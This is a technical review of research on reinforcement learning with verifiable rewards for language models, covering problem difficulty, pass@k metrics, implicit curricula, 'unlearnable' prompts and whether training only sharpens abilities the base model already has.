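Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned early. In a small experiment, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. The more uneven the digit frequencies were in the initial training, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits during GRPO.

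They also examined published language models and found that RLVR changes a model so little that a linear approximation around the starting model predicts the trained model's outputs well. The same approximation fails badly for supervised fine-tuning. If RLVR mostly adjusts features that a model already has, the model should improve slowly on problems that need new features. The comparison is consistent with this account, but it does not test whether the hard problems are hard because the model lacks the features they need.

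### How much of the disagreement comes from the metric?

Much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from measuring pass@1 in one and pass@128 in the other. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to its pass@1 and practically nothing to its pass@128, which was already almost 1. Raising another problem's pass rate from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to its pass@1, but takes its pass@128 from 12% to 72%. A training set that mainly produces the second kind of change will therefore barely improve pass@1 while greatly improving pass@128. The two studies agree on single attempts, since Nguyen and colleagues also found that training on hard problems barely raised accuracy on those problems.

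Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, show the effect of the metric without changing the dataset. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on software engineering tasks and varied only the weight on each prompt. To describe the results, they convert each pass rate to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit

log-odds after = Λ + ν × log-odds before + noise

Λ is an improvement that all prompts share. If ν is 1, every prompt gains equally on this scale, and if ν is above 1, easier prompts gain more than harder ones. The measured ν for Dr. GRPO is 1.23. If Λ were 1.5, for example, a 50% pass rate would rise to 82% whatever the value of ν, but a 1% pass rate would rise to only 1.5% with a ν of 1.23, compared with 4.3% if ν were 1.

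This changes how much extra attempts help. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls approximately as k^(−b). Training with Dr. GRPO lowered b from 0.39 to 0.34, so doubling the number of attempts removed about 21% of the remaining failures instead of 24%. With MaxRL, b fell only to 0.37, and with a weight that peaks at a pass rate of one third, it stayed at 0.39. Dr. GRPO still produced the largest shared improvement, so it was a reasonable choice when the model gets only one attempt.

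Training on a set of prompts also affects the model's performance on other tasks. On tasks the model had never trained on, pass@1 rose from 0.44 to 0.77, about as much as on the training tasks (0.44 to 0.74). This makes it hard to predict the effect of a training set from the pass rates of its prompts alone.

The two studies of hard problems differ in how they define "hard" as well as in their metrics. The sample-difficulty study includes every problem that the starting model failed eight times, whether or not the model could ever learn to solve it. Nguyen and colleagues first trained a model on the whole dataset, removed every problem that the trained model never solved in 64 attempts, and took their hard set from the rest. This filter probably removed many of the problems with wrong reference answers, along with those far beyond the model. They also trained a different model, for about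 nine times as many steps. Separating the effects of these differences would take an experiment that trains on both kinds of hard set and reports both pass@1 and pass@128.

### Problems the model always solves

As models improve, problems they always solve take up more of the training set. This wastes compute, and training on very easy problems may also make a model's answers less varied. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that GRPO's extra weight on very easy problems contributes to the loss of coverage when a dataset contains many of them. The drop in pass@128 after training on easy problems is consistent with this conjecture. Neither observation isolates the effect of the extra weight, so the evidence is indirect.

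As an alternative to collecting harder problems, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, made easy problems useful for training by starting the model partway through one of its own rare mistakes. They sampled 128 rollouts for each of the 7,500 problems in MATH from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found 2,147 problems with between 121 and 127 successes. For each of these, they took one failed rollout and cut it off at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They added to the prompt the truncated attempt from which the model recovered closest to half the time, then trained as usual. The model now had to notice that the reasoning so far had gone wrong and still reach the right answer, which lowered its pass rate on the problem from near 1 to near 0.5.

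The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose substantially:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems, unchanged | 40.7% |
| The same problems with failed beginnings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new medium problems from a harder dataset | 44.0% |

The improvement matches that from new medium-difficulty problems, which suggests that the model could learn more from the nearly solved problems than ordinary sampling allowed. Repeating the procedure with new mistakes from the trained model raised the average slightly further, to 45.0%.

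The method also made the model rely less on its own earlier reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested this on 131 problems by giving each model the first 30% of one of its rollouts. A wrong beginning lowered the starting model's accuracy by 12.0 points and the trained model's by only 6.5. But the trained model also gained less from a correct beginning, 12.1 points compared with the starting model's 20.0. The experiments cover only one small model and only mathematics. Finding the mistakes also takes a lot of compute, as the initial search alone required 960,000 rollouts.

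### What a developer gives up

Removing problems that the model never solves saves compute and avoids some of the lucky shortcuts and wrong reference answers. But it also removes problems that the model could have learned from once it had improved, and a developer who filters only once never finds out which ones those were. Dynamic sampling keeps unsolved problems in the pool, but it uses compute to repeatedly sample groups that it then discards.

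Giving more weight to rare successes helps coverage, but it also makes verifier mistakes more harmful, because an answer that passes by luck gets the extra weight too. On programming problems, Decugis and colleagues found that a compromise worked best: weights that peaked at pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the highest pass@100.

FADE reverses the usual progression from easy to hard problems. It gives the most weight to problems whose pass rate matches the model's current average, so it starts with hard problems and moves towards easier ones as the model improves. This order is based on the expectation that most problems still unsolved late in training will never be learned. On one programming benchmark, FADE beat the best fixed weights at every k tested. *P1-VL* moves from easy to hard, and no experiment has yet compared the two schedules on the same model.

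The choice of difficulty depends partly on how people will use the model. If it has to get an answer right on the first attempt, training on medium problems is efficient, and losing some coverage may not matter. If users can sample many answers and check them reliably, as with code that has good tests, rare successes matter more. A developer who plans further rounds of RLVR also has reason to preserve them, since the next round can't reinforce correct answers to a problem the model no longer solves at all.

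## What happens to hard prompts over a training run?

A model can still make progress on a prompt that gives no gradient, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. An update from one prompt also changes the model's answers to the others.

Suppose the trainer takes a small step of size η along ∇p_A, the gradient of the pass rate on prompt A. To a first approximation, the log-odds of solving another prompt, B, change by

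η ∇p_A · (g₊ − g₋)

where g₊ and g₋ are the average log-probability gradients over B's correct and incorrect rollouts. B's pass rate does not appear as a factor here, so the p(1 − p) that makes learning from a hard prompt so slow does not hold B back. If the two directions agree, B improves without ever earning a reward. If they point opposite ways, B gets worse.

Much of a model's progress on a hard prompt is invisible because it happens while successes are still rare. Raising the pass rate from 0.01% to 1% takes about the same change in log-odds as raising it from 1% to 50%, yet even at 1%, about 92% of groups of eight samples contain no success. Steady improvement can therefore look like a long run of failures followed by a sudden breakthrough.

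Prakash and Buvanesh found that a model trained directly on star graphs with ten branches of ten nodes solved none of them. After training only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model solved about 65% of the larger graphs. Training on an equal mix of both sizes raised its success rate on the larger graphs to about 85%.

Other easy graphs did not help. When the researchers mixed in graphs with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the large graphs before answering. When they mixed in graphs with branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. But a mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so a trainer does not have to know in advance which easy problems will help.

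### A ladder of difficulty

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, developed a theory of when learning to solve easier problems enables a model to learn harder ones. They call the effect an implicit curriculum because the model progresses from easy to hard problems even though training mixes all difficulties from the start.

In the theory, each problem is a chain of L operations on a starting state, and the model earns a reward only if it reaches the right final state. The model is a small transformer that can already carry out a single operation but must learn which operation in the prompt to use at each step. Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the pass rate is about Δ^L, and the gradient is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ).

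If Δ is 0.9, for example, the pass rate is 59% for 5 operations, 21% for 15 and 0.9% for 45. The actual differences are larger, because a longer prompt gives the model more operations to confuse, which lowers Δ.

The factor 1 − Δ makes the gradient from short problems fade as the model masters them. If the next problems are only a few times longer, the model starts to earn rewards on them before that gradient fades, and it improves on both lengths together. If they are much longer, the short problems produce very little gradient by the time the model could use it to learn the long ones. The model then goes through a long plateau of tiny improvements until it begins to solve the long problems, after which it masters them quickly. Huang and colleagues prove that increasing the length in modest steps shortens the plateaus by a factor that grows as a power of the number of possible states.

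They tested the idea on language models by training them with GRPO to multiply two numbers of equal length. When trained on a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached over 90% accuracy on three-digit or four-digit numbers within 100 steps, but stayed at zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 steps. When it was trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, accuracy rose on one length after another and reached a non-trivial level even on the longest problems. With a mixture of only three, six and nine digits, the model went through a long plateau and never solved the nine-digit problems in the tests. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed the same contrast between a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits and one with larger gaps, of 4, 10 and 18 digits.

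The comparison is fairer for the smaller model because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. For the larger model, the widely spaced mixture also contains much harder problems. In both cases, only length makes a problem harder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems can also be harder because they need rarer skills, which their theory does not cover.

### When easier problems get in the way

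The same approach failed on mathematics problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems that it almost never solved, either alone or with 256 easier ones. Adding problems with a pass rate of about 30% sped up early progress on the hard set, but the share of hard problems that the model could solve in 32 attempts levelled off lower than when it trained on the hard problems alone. When the added problems had a pass rate of about 60%, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones.

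In another experiment, the model trained on just one hard problem and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still needed many more steps than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a term from the 2019 paper *Ray Interference*, which studied plateaus in reinforcement learning before it was used on language models. A model that learns from its own attempts gets most of its signal from tasks it already performs fairly well. The resulting updates improve those tasks further and can hold back progress on the others, which produce almost no signal to counteract this effect.

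The difference from the multiplication results probably comes from how much the problems have in common. Multiplying nine-digit numbers uses the same procedure as multiplying five-digit ones, with more steps. Qu and colleagues chose the easier problems in their main experiment by pass rate, which doesn't show whether they need the same skills as the hard ones. In the two-problem experiment, they measured relatedness by the similarity of the problem texts, but problems with similar wording can need different methods.

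Training can also undo earlier progress. In an experiment in *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trains a model on one problem at a time, returning to an earlier problem raised the model's success on it from 11 of 16 rollouts to 16 of 16, but success on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, since the batch contains no other problems to help preserve what the model has learned.

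*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed 150 problems through a longer run, with 320 rollouts per problem at each checkpoint. The model solved 91 of them at step 50. By step 275, it no longer solved 33 of those 91 and solved no new ones. The researchers then sampled up to 2,048 more rollouts for each lost problem and found no correct solutions. For 33 matched problems that the model had kept solving, they found a correct solution to every one within 64 rollouts, which suggests that the losses were not just bad luck in sampling. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a possible cause called negative interference, in which updates that help with some problems increasingly lower the probability of correct solutions to others as training continues.

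### Jumps from unsolved to solved

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model is about to solve a prompt for the first time. They counted a prompt as solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 prompts for ten steps, found the step at which the most prompts went from unsolved to solved, and repeated the training from that step with different random samples.

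In one version of the continued training, an average of 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other version, the averages were 118 and 103. Many of these changes may be sampling noise. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts, so it would appear to go from unsolved to solved between two checks about 25% of the time, and from solved to unsolved just as often. A single change to solved is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

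Zhu and colleagues found that failed rollouts had higher entropy near the beginning on prompts the model later solved than on prompts that stayed unsolved, where the model committed to one approach sooner. Entropy here describes the model's next-token probabilities, and is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is much more likely than the rest. To score a rollout, they convert the entropy at each token into an effective number of choices, then divide the average over the first 20% of the rollout by the average over the whole rollout.

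The signal is weak for individual prompts. In a test on programming problems with another model, a similar score ranked a prompt that was about to be solved above one that wasn't in about 61% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. To get the clearest separation, the researchers had to widen the window from the first 20% of the rollout to the first half, and they chose the wider window using the same data.

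Their training method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO), uses the score to learn from groups in which every rollout fails. If any rollout in a group succeeds, NAPO applies ordinary GRPO. If all fail, it rescales their scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then negates them to get the advantages. Three failures with scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 would get advantages of 0, −0.5 and −1.

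A penalty moves probability to other tokens, which is most useful when the model still has several plausible alternatives. When the model is almost certain of a token, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, so a penalty changes little. This is the rationale for penalising most heavily the kind of failure that tends to precede success.

After 200 steps, the pass@256 scores were as follows:

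| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

NAPO beat GRPO by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, but each competition has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to three problems in 2024 and two in 2025. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark meant to test whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, the model trained with NAPO scored below the starting model.

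Ranking the failures seems to matter. Giving every failure in an all-failure group the same advantage of −0.1 produced lower pass@256 scores than NAPO on all four benchmarks, and a uniform −1 produced much lower scores still. But these comparisons appear to use only one training run per method, and results were mixed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where NAPO scored higher than GRPO on three benchmarks but lower on AIME 2025 (13.3% compared with 20.0%).

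### Is an occasional success enough?

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports that for many hard prompts, the pass rate does not climb even after the model produces a correct rollout, which gives GRPO something to reinforce.

The researchers call a prompt hard if the model initially solves it less than 10% of the time. A hard prompt is "unlearnable" if the model solves it at least once during training but its pass rate is still below 10% when performance on a separate validation set stops improving. They estimate this pass rate from 32 rollouts. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only prompts that got the same label every time. The last column below gives the remaining hard prompts, on which the runs disagreed.

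| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | No success in at least one run | Runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

A shortage of correct rollouts does not seem to fully explain why the model fails to learn some hard prompts. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling 32 rollouts per prompt and training on exactly one correct and seven incorrect ones, reusing a saved correct rollout when they found no new one. Learnable prompts still improved more than unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone, with groups of 64, did not meaningfully raise their reward.

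Loosening GRPO's clipping, which caps how far one update can change a token's probability, and removing its KL penalty made no difference, although both of these standard parts could also suppress rare successes. Even with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model, the unlearnable prompts lagged behind while the learnable and easy ones improved.

Easier versions of the problems did not help much. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into subproblems. The model learned the subproblems well but barely improved on the originals. Together with the results of Qu and colleagues, this suggests that it is hard to build a series of gradually harder problems for ordinary mathematics.

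To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 100 prompts from each group, averaged the gradients of the correct rollouts for each prompt, and compared the directions of these averages across prompts. Easy prompts had very similar gradients. The gradients of unlearnable prompts differed from those of the other groups and from one another, so training on other prompts would do little to help with them. The researchers conclude that the model represents these problems badly and that RLVR can do little to fix this.

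Some correct answers also came from reasoning that was not worth reinforcing. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It mistook the region for a square, gave the square corners outside the allowed range, multiplied its area by an unexplained factor of one eighth and got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding a lucky answer like this makes the mistakes behind it more likely, and they are unlikely to produce the right answer again. GPT-5-mini, which rated the reasoning in correct rollouts, gave lower scores on unlearnable prompts than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

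Further pretraining may help. Two versions of a Llama model trained on 20 billion more tokens before any reinforcement learning had more similar gradients on hard problems. But this comparison measured only gradients, so it does not establish that RLVR could then teach the models to solve those problems.

### Do these prompts really fail to improve?

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues re-examined the result in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (September 2026), using the smallest of the three models. They trained it five times on 1,023 problems and tracked the prompt groups that Chen and colleagues had published. The average reward per 100 steps rose by 3.3 percentage points on unlearnable prompts, about a third of the 11.0-point rise on learnable prompts, and by 36.7 points on easy ones. In a separate check with 256 rollouts per prompt, the pass rate on unlearnable prompts rose by 12 to 13 points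 over 120 steps, enough to bring the group's average above the 10% cut-off.

A lower starting pass rate could explain part of the remaining difference. Going from 2% to 8% is about the same change in log-odds as going from 8% to 28%, but it adds 6 percentage points rather than 20. The unlearnable prompts probably had lower pass rates, since 32% of their groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 47% for the learnable ones.

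Which prompts belong in the group is much less certain than the group's slow progress. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 prompts that the model solved in at most 10% of 128 rollouts. The original rule excludes any prompt that earned no reward in at least one training run, which leaves 74 prompts after five runs. Excluding only prompts that earned no reward in any of the five runs leaves 228, and applying the rule to one run at a time leaves between 145 and 150.

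Adding runs makes the original rule stricter, because each run is another chance for a prompt to earn no reward. A prompt received about 53 rollouts per run. With a constant pass rate of 2%, it would go unrewarded in a given run about a third of the time, and in at least one of five runs about 87% of the time. Of the 218 prompts that the rule removed for earning no reward, the model still solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 rollouts.

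The 10% cut-off adds more noise. A prompt with a true pass rate of 15% has a 27% chance of three or fewer successes in 32 rollouts, which would get it labelled hard. To measure the effect, Chakma and colleagues labelled the same prompts twice and divided the number labelled hard both times by the number labelled hard at least once. With 32 rollouts, this agreement was 0.80 for two tests of the same trained model and 0.75 for models from different training runs. Most of the apparent disagreement between training runs therefore came from sampling.

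They also used the spread of pass rates to predict how many rollouts reliable labels would need:

| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

The figure for 242 is an extrapolation beyond the data. For 40 and 64 rollouts, which are within the range of the data, the researchers fixed their predictions before collecting the samples, and the measured agreement was about 0.03 higher than predicted both times. The numbers would differ for another model or dataset, because they depend on how many prompts lie near the cut-off. One large test also worked better than several smaller ones. A single test with 128 rollouts gave an agreement of 0.88, while requiring a prompt to fall below the cut-off in four separate tests of 32 gave 0.79.

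Training can still work when the labels are unreliable. Chakma and colleagues removed either the 21% of prompts that all five runs had flagged as hard or the 40% that at least one run had flagged. Accuracy on 500 new problems was 31.2% and 31.0% respectively, compared with 31.4% after training on all the prompts. Filtering prompts with eight rollouts may reduce overall accuracy only slightly, even though many labels are wrong, but explaining why training fails on particular prompts requires far more samples.

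The gradient evidence is also weaker than it first appeared. Hard prompts produce fewer correct rollouts, so their average gradients are noisier, and noise makes any two gradients look less alike. In the reanalysis, gradient similarity among easy prompts was 2.3 times that among unlearnable ones. Using 11 correct rollouts for every prompt reduced the ratio to 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88). Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and these were probably among the easier ones. The original study sampled 1,000 rollouts per prompt, compared with 200 in the reanalysis, so noise may have affected its result less.

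On some hard prompts, the model improves slowly even after it has solved them, and the gradients from these prompts still seem to differ from those of other prompts. The cause is still unknown. A shortage of useful updates does not fully explain the slow progress, since 22% of the unlearnable prompts received at least as many as the average learnable prompt and still lagged behind.

This evidence all comes from small models. The original study used models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the new training runs used only the smaller one. The new runs also limited answers to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120, which cuts off more attempts at hard problems than at easy ones. A larger model might solve the same prompts easily but learn a different group slowly, or its representations might be good enough for it to learn hard prompts from only occasional successes.

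## What is the evidence that training only sharpens existing abilities?

RLVR makes correct answers more frequent, but many researchers doubt that it makes many new problems solvable. They think training mostly sharpens the model, which means it raises the probability of solutions that the starting model would already produce if sampled often enough. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in 2025, and much of the later debate is a response to it.

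### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, giving both the same large number of attempts at each problem. If training had made many new problems solvable, the trained model should have stayed ahead no matter how many attempts both got.

For mathematics, the researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. They also tested two programming models and a model that solves mathematics problems containing images.

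On every benchmark, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, many of them from physics, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, when each had 128 attempts per problem. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, were nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

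The curves can cross when training makes some problems much easier for the model and others nearly impossible. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 10% to 90% on half of a test set and lowers it from 1% to zero on the other half. Pass@1 then rises from 5.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

In Yue and colleagues' experiments, training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 narrowed the gap slightly, as did raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's. The starting model still scored higher at large k, so the loss of variety explains only part of the difference.

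### Could the starting model have written the same answers?

After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more Minerva problems on nearly every attempt, and there were fewer that it solved only rarely, such as on 10% or 20% of attempts. But there were also more problems that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model had also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

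Yue and colleagues then used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to measure how predictable the trained model's answers were under the starting model. A perplexity of 1.2 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of about 83%. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the starting model's own more predictable answers. The researchers took this as evidence that the starting model could already produce the trained model's answers.

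This evidence is much more limited than the pass@k curves. It covers 16 answers from each model on only two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average over the whole answer, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a probability of 0.001, they raise its perplexity by only about 7%, but the model has a 1 in 10^30 chance of sampling all ten.

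The hand-checked reasoning is more convincing. The researchers checked the starting model's rare successes and also the trained model's, on problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The trained model gave at least one answer with sound reasoning on 23 of 25 GSM8K problems and four of six AIME problems, one fewer in each case than the starting model. The starting model's rare successes were therefore about as sound as the trained model's.

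### Other algorithms and distillation

The crossing could have been specific to GRPO, so Yue and colleagues trained the same starting model separately with six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested on 821 others. For each algorithm, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the starting model's pass@256. The gap ranged only from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO. With every algorithm, the trained model still could not reliably solve most of the problems that the starting model solved only occasionally.

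Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored well above the original at every k. But DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with RLVR, starting from a much larger model. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can gain coverage from outside examples, but not whether DeepSeek-R1's abilities came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

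### How often do the curves really cross?

An apparent crossing between two pass@k curves can be sampling noise, especially on a benchmark with 30 problems. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) therefore computes a confidence band for the difference between the curves over the full range of k. Yang counts a crossing as established only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

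Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model narrowly met the standard, and none did after correction for testing many models. The original crossings could still be real, because Yang used different problems and a weak test can miss a real loss.

Whether the curves crossed depended on the token limit. At 8,000 tokens they did not cross, and the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, an RLVR-trained version of it. At 16,000 tokens the curves visibly crossed, but the crossing lacked statistical support. At 32,000 tokens the crossing was established. A tight limit can therefore cut off solutions that the starting model would have finished.

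Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts per problem, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. Supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout, which fits the earlier contrast with distillation.

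These results confirm that RLVR can reduce coverage, but they change the explanation. Yang found that performance on hard problems improved on average, but that the trained model settled on the same wrong answer for 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the curves cross if and only if the losses extend far enough into the hardest problems the starting model can solve.

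### What the theory proves

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why RLVR might be unable to extend a model's abilities. If the starting model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, that answer is never sampled, so it never earns a reward and no update based on the samples can reinforce it. The trained model therefore also gives it zero probability, and even with unlimited attempts it can't solve any problem that the starting model could never solve.

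As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this condition rarely holds for a standard language model, so with unlimited attempts both models would eventually solve everything. The condition also doesn't cover answers that never appear during training, because their probability can still rise through updates from other answers and prompts. For example, Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to solve large star graphs by training only on smaller ones.

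For answers with tiny but non-zero probabilities, Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how likely one update can make them. Without deliberate exploration, it is

e^β (τ + √(2δ))

where τ is the cut-off below which an answer counts as rare, β controls how strongly the update favours rewarded answers, and δ limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model had already moved from the starting model. The researchers conclude that rare answers stay negligible when these quantities are small.

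But the limit on an answer's probability is low only if β, τ and δ are extremely small. Even with β and τ at zero, a δ of 0.01 allows a probability of up to 14%, and a limit of 0.1% requires a δ of 0.0000005. Many training runs don't explicitly limit the divergence, and Yue and colleagues removed the KL penalty in their comparison of algorithms. The limit also applies to each answer separately, while the pass rate is the total probability of all correct answers.

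Wu and colleagues also analyse an idealised update that multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A factor of 1,000 raises a pass rate of 0.01% to about 9%, and the chance of solving the problem within 16 attempts from 0.16% to 78%. Because every correct answer was already possible before the update, this is sharpening in the theorem's sense, but it counts as extension if ability is measured by success within 16 attempts.

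This idealised update cannot lower pass@k, so the coverage lost in real runs must come from something it leaves out, such as small samples or how an update on one prompt affects other prompts.

### Counting gained and lost problems

Wu and colleagues also recorded which problems each model solved at least once. They drew 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 2,048 per problem in other subjects for the first three models below, and half as many for the next two. They tested the last model only on mathematics, with 256 samples per problem. The final two columns show losses as a share of the problems the starting model solved, and gains as a share of those it did not.

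| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Share of solved problems lost | Share of unsolved problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 36 | 163 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 28 | 56 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 26 | 86 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 8 | 23 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 16 | 23 | 0.9% | 3.5% |
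| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 83 | 104 | 12.0% | 12.2% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, which supports the sharpening view. But the starting models had already solved most of the problems, so training could add few new ones. On MATH-500, the starting model for ProRL solved 498 of the 500 problems, leaving only two unsolved. Five of the six models gained a larger share of the previously unsolved problems than they lost of the previously solved ones. Some of the gains and losses are also sampling noise.

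Familiar benchmarks add to this difficulty. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that old test problems may appear in a model's pretraining data, so that it can recall a solution after a few tries. Performance on such problems is weak evidence of what RLVR can add on unfamiliar ones.

Critics also object that most training runs are too short for the model to discover anything new, but the evidence in mathematics gives this only limited support. When Wu and colleagues followed one 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, the number of OlympiadBench problems it had gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, while the number it had lost rose from 22 to 61. ProRL, a model trained for deliberately longer, also lost more problems than it gained. However, it improved greatly on some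 logic puzzles that the starting model rarely solved, and controlled experiments have since found clearer cases of training extending a model's abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that some problems that had gone unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during standard training, although losses increasingly offset these gains.

### Getting the gains without training

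If RLVR only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the starting model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sharpening the distribution over whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model begins with A 40% of the time, always leading to the same answer, and with B 60% of the time, leading equally often to two different answers. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to one makes the probability of B 84%. Doing the same with the probabilities of whole answers makes the probability of A 61%, because A leads to the single most likely answer.

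Computing the sharpened distribution exactly would require listing every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their sampler generates a block of text, picks a random earlier position and regenerates everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version, mainly by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. It repeats this ten times per block, which uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but needs no training, problem set or verifier.

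These are the single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO training on MATH:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 and beat the GRPO-trained model on programming, which was not part of its GRPO training. Power sampling also kept the starting model's coverage at large k. But lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% of the MATH-500 gain, so much of the apparent benefit of training came from comparing it with a poor sampling setting. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a different sampler for the same distribution and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

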